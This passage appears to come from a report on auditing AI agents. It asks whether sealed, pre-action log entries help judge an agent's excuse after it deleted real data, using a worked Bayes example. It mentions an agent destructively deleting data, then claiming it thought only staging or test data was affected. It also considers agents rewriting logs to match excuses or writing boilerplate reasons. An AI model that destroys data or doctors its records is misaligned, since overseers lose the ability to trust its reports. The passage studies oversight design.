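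Reruns require the same version of the model and a copy of the drive from before the deletion. They are harder to do safely if the agent sent emails or used a live service. A long context may contain hundreds of possible causes, and a record made in advance can help the researcher choose which to remove first.

### How much a sealed entry adds

Suppose the agent says after the loss that it believed the deletion affected only test data, much as the PocketOS agent said it had assumed that its deletion would affect only staging. Let *p* be the prior probability that the agent really held this belief when it acted. Let *t* be the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if it did, and *f* the probability of seeing the same evidence if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent held the belief, given the evidence, is

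*pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The numbers below are invented, and *p* is 0.3 throughout.

| Evidence that mentions the belief | *t* | *f* | Probability that the agent held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later account | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Sealed entry from before the deletion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Entry that the agent could have rewritten | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The later account raises the probability that the agent held the belief only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or 0.36. An agent that never held the belief would still often claim it after the deletion, because it is a plausible excuse. Such an agent would be much less likely to mention the belief before the deletion, when there was nothing to excuse, so the sealed entry raises the probability to 0.77.

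If the agent can rewrite the entry after learning of the loss, it can make the entry fit its excuse. In the example, this raises *f* from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the probability to 0.41, so almost all of the entry's value came from the agent being unable to alter it.

A sealed entry can also count against the agent. If it doesn't mention the belief, the probability falls from 0.3 to about 0.09. If the entry does mention it, the later account adds little. Treating the two as independent evidence raises the probability to only 0.82, and they aren't independent if the agent reread the entry before answering.

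These figures concern only whether the agent held the belief. To test whether the belief caused the deletion, the researcher could rerun the task with a clear statement that the folder holds real data. If the agent still deletes the folder just as often, the belief probably wasn't decisive.

### Boilerplate, cost and missed causes

An agent that has to give a reason at every step may start repeating the same sentence. Suppose it writes "this is only test data" before 80% of deletions, whether or not it has reason to think so. Then *t* and *f* are both 0.8, so the sealed entry leaves the probability at 0.3. A developer could estimate *f* by finding cases where the agent had just seen real data in a folder and counting how often it still wrote that sentence.

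To discourage boilerplate, Sato's draft requires an agent retrying an action to say what failed, what has changed and why it now expects to succeed. If the answer is vague, the software logs a warning but can still accept the entry. The June 10 version also lets simple agents submit a shorter entry, for which the software records the reason as "UNSPECIFIED" and the confidence as 0.5. Such an entry can show when the agent requested an action but not why.

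Sealing the records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a program which checked each tool call and kept signed, hash-chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. In their test, the program blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They were testing their own program, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

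The 8.3 milliseconds don't include the time a model would need to write a reason. At 100 words per entry, an agent that takes 200 steps would write 20,000 extra words. If those words stay in its context, compaction happens sooner. In an example in the June 10 draft, a single payment that needs a person's approval produces nine log entries. Developers could reduce this overhead by requiring full entries only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments.

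Full records can also expose private information, so *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* recommends storing categories, reason codes and hashes instead of the full transcript. This protects users but leaves an investigator with less to compare with the agent's later account, since a code for "cleanup" would fit almost any explanation of the missing folder.

A sincere entry can also miss a cause the agent was unaware of, and the agent may repeat the omission in its later account. Sealing the entry can make this worse, because a researcher who rightly trusts that it is authentic may stop looking for other causes. After a serious failure, it is therefore worth rerunning the task with other likely influences removed, even when the agent's two accounts agree.

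Literature searches turn up no study that directly compares anchored and unanchored explanations of agents' failures, so how much anchoring improves accuracy in practice is unknown. The closest work is probably by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who compared coding agents' plans, logs and final reports but didn't test whether access to a plan helped anyone identify the cause of a failure.

The study suggests two practical problems. Fewer than half of the sessions had both a log and a plan that its program could recover, so investigators can't count on agents to state their plans unprompted. The model it used as a judge also gave agents credit far more often than a human reader of the same log did. If developers use a model to compare an agent's account with the record, it may accept accounts that a person would reject.

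Researchers could test this directly by planting a cause of failure, such as a misleading note, and requiring half of the agents to write sealed entries. People who didn't know about the note would then try to identify the cause, some from the agent's later account alone and others from both the account and the entry. Comparing the agents that wrote entries with those that didn't would show whether having to write one changes what an agent does.
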